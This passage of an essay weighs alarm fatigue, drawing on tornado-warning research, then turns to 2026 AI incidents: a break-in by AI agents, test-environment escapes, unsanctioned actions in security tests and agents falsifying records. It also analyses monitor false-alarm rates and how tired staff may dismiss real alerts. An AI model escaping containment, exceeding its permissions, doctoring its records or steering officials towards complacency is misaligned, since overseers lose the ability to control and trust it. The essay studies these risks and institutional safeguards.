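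*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher where false alarms were one standard deviation more common. But *Crying Wolf* (Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, 1998), a survey of Carolina coast residents, found that an unnecessary evacuation order before one hurricane had little effect on whether people left before the next.

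In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where tornado warnings are common. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, yet the local false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. People also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The studies may disagree partly because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, while the surveys relied on people's own reports.

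A false alarm is also different from a near miss, in which the danger was real and luck or a late reaction prevented the worst. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people take more risks after a near miss if they think of it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions if they think of it as a disaster that almost happened.

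The Hugging Face break-in was closer to a near miss than a false alarm, and people have interpreted it both ways. The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little harm it did. Astral Codex Ten replied that if the first symptom of a cancer is a mild cough, the patient shouldn't conclude that the cancer is mild. An AI adviser could nudge an official towards complacency without hiding anything, just by stressing how little damage the agents had done.

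The summer of 2026 brought many other alarms. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) listed escapes from test environments at Anthropic and Meta, a synthetic virus that Stanford researchers had made with AI, and 19 unsanctioned actions by models in British security tests. Public concern was nonetheless high by autumn, which suggests that repeated alarms had not quickly dulled it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cited a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

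These polls are evidence against widespread numbness, though they don't show whether concern would have been higher with fewer alarms. Saying one is worried is also much easier than giving up a useful product or voting on the issue. The tornado studies, by contrast, were about whether people acted.

The dulling may be more likely among the staff who answer the alarms. Suppose that one in 10,000 agent runs contains a serious violation, and that a monitor catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. Only about 9% of its alerts would be real. After ten false alarms in a night, a tired engineer could easily dismiss the eleventh alert. OpenAI has a rule that guards against this, provided that staff keep following it when a pause would delay a release. It says they should pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. In June, before the rule existed,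 staff investigated a real alert and advised that the test didn't need to stop.

### Will ordinary institutions cope?

Some experts expect societies to handle AI much as they have handled other powerful inventions. The best-known defenders of this view are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI will have small effects. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that will act on its own. They expect it to spread through the economy over decades, and they think most benefits and risks appear when people put it to use. That would give companies, courts and regulators many opportunities to correct mistakes.

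Much of what followed the break-in fits this account. Engineers found and closed the holes, a state sued, competitors formed an alliance and auditors got involved. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the accidents that complex, tightly connected systems are bound to produce. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, yet it led to a presidential commission and stricter rules. Before the break-in, some AI security experts predicted that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make politicians act, according to Fortune (2026).

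*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the view is popular partly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't an argument against the view. The break-in provides a better objection. It happened inside a company before the main model involved had been released, so regulators who wait for a product to reach its users would have had no chance to prevent it.

Ordinary institutions also need evidence they can trust. Air accident investigators can learn from a crash because the flight recorder survives and the pilots can't rewrite it. At OpenAI, agents had falsified some of the records, the company controlled access to them, and investigators needed another AI to read the records. Even an institution that works as designed can reach the wrong conclusion from records like these.

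This objection is compatible with *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want better incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Khlaaf, who thinks the break-in was plain negligence, wants stricter audits than the companies have accepted. People who disagree about whether AI could ever take over can therefore agree on tamper-proof logs and compulsory investigations.

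They may still disagree about whether institutions can work fast enough. After the break-in, METR called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to its cause in training and check whether the developer's planned repairs would remove it. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months. That would be quick for an aviation investigation, but in *AI 2027* OpenBrain takes about as long to replace Agent-4 with Agent-5.
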